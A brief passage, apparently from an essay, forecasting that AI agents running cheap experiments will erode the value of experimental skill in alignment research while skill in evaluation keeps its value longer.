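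If the comparison with earlier fields is poor, the second expectation will probably fail first, at least for experiments. Experimental skill kept its value in those fields because people had to test every new method, but Chen and colleagues' agents did that kind of testing for a few dollars an hour. Skill in evaluation should keep its value longer, because the agents could improve only what somebody had already found a way to measure.

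The first expectation would be the next to come true, since many people in alignment earn their living by running experiments. An early sign would be organisations hiring fewer people to run experiments even as their budgets grew.
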